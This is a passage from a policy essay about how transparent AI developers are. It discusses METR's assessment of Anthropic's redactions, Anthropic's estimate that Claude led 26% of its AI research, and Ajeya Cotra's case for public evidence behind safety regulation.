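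Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of a company's motives. Amodei listed several, including strict biological safeguards and support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, while conceding that a critic could find ulterior motives for each. They make it more believable that Anthropic cares about safety, but they don't show why it removed a particular paragraph. A reviewer who has seen the paragraph doesn't need to know anyone's motives to say whether it would help someone do harm. METR could also count how many of the important redactions were made on each ground, so readers could see how much of the secrecy was purely commercial.

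### How much of its research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

This is a partly public model of AI research. It describes how quickly AI is taking over the work from people, but omits which tasks Claude leads and which obstacles remain. A rival learns that research can be automated on this scale, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, but doesn't learn how to do it.

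The omissions make the figure hard to use. If it measured shares of working time, and every task Claude led now took no time, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. Yet on 5 November, the day METR published its assessment, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Both figures can be right, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and Anthropic may have gained speed in other ways, such as by using more computing power. But nobody can work out one figure from the other without knowing which tasks were holding research back.

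Outsiders also can't repeat the ratings, because they don't have the tasks, but they can still follow the trend if Anthropic keeps the same method. Two more doublings would take the figure past 100%, so the growth since February can't continue for long, and the tasks that Claude takes over last may matter most.

People have already used the figure in policy arguments. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, included it in a list of nine things that fit poorly with the company's calls for caution. Amodei called it ordinary business that predated the company's proposal to slow down. They could argue about what the number meant for Anthropic's promises because both could see it.

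### Secret evidence for public laws

The demand for openness is strongest when someone wants to turn a private judgement into a rule for everybody. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast used OpenAI's scaling results, now works at METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that controlling the risk will probably require common technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, and that people can't develop such standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra writes that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but as far as possible they should be able to read the evidence and decide for themselves what it means.

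Cotra gives three reasons. Companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists would be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much less than employees from faster development, so they would weigh safety against speed differently. And if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one.

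People who seek laws based on secret evidence owe the public unusually open reasoning about everything else. This applies to Anthropic, which by Amodei's account played a key role in SB 53, and which has shared a draft federal bill with Congress. A company can act on private reasons if it only wants to be cautious with its own models, but once it wants competitors to accept the same restrictions, they can fairly ask for its reasons.

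One reply, based on Anthropic's position, is that some of the evidence would help people who misuse AI or race to build it, so publishing it could increase the danger that the law is meant to reduce. Cotra's first reason strengthens this reply, because competitors who study a public report for its safety methods will also read whatever it contains about capabilities. Cotra accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

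How much openness is enough depends on what the law demands. Public evidence alone, including METR's complaint that Anthropic's case was inadequate, can justify requiring companies to keep records and admit outside reviewers. A law that stopped companies from automating their research beyond a certain point would burden them far more, and its supporters would have to show where the danger begins. Much of the best evidence on that question is in the part of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted.
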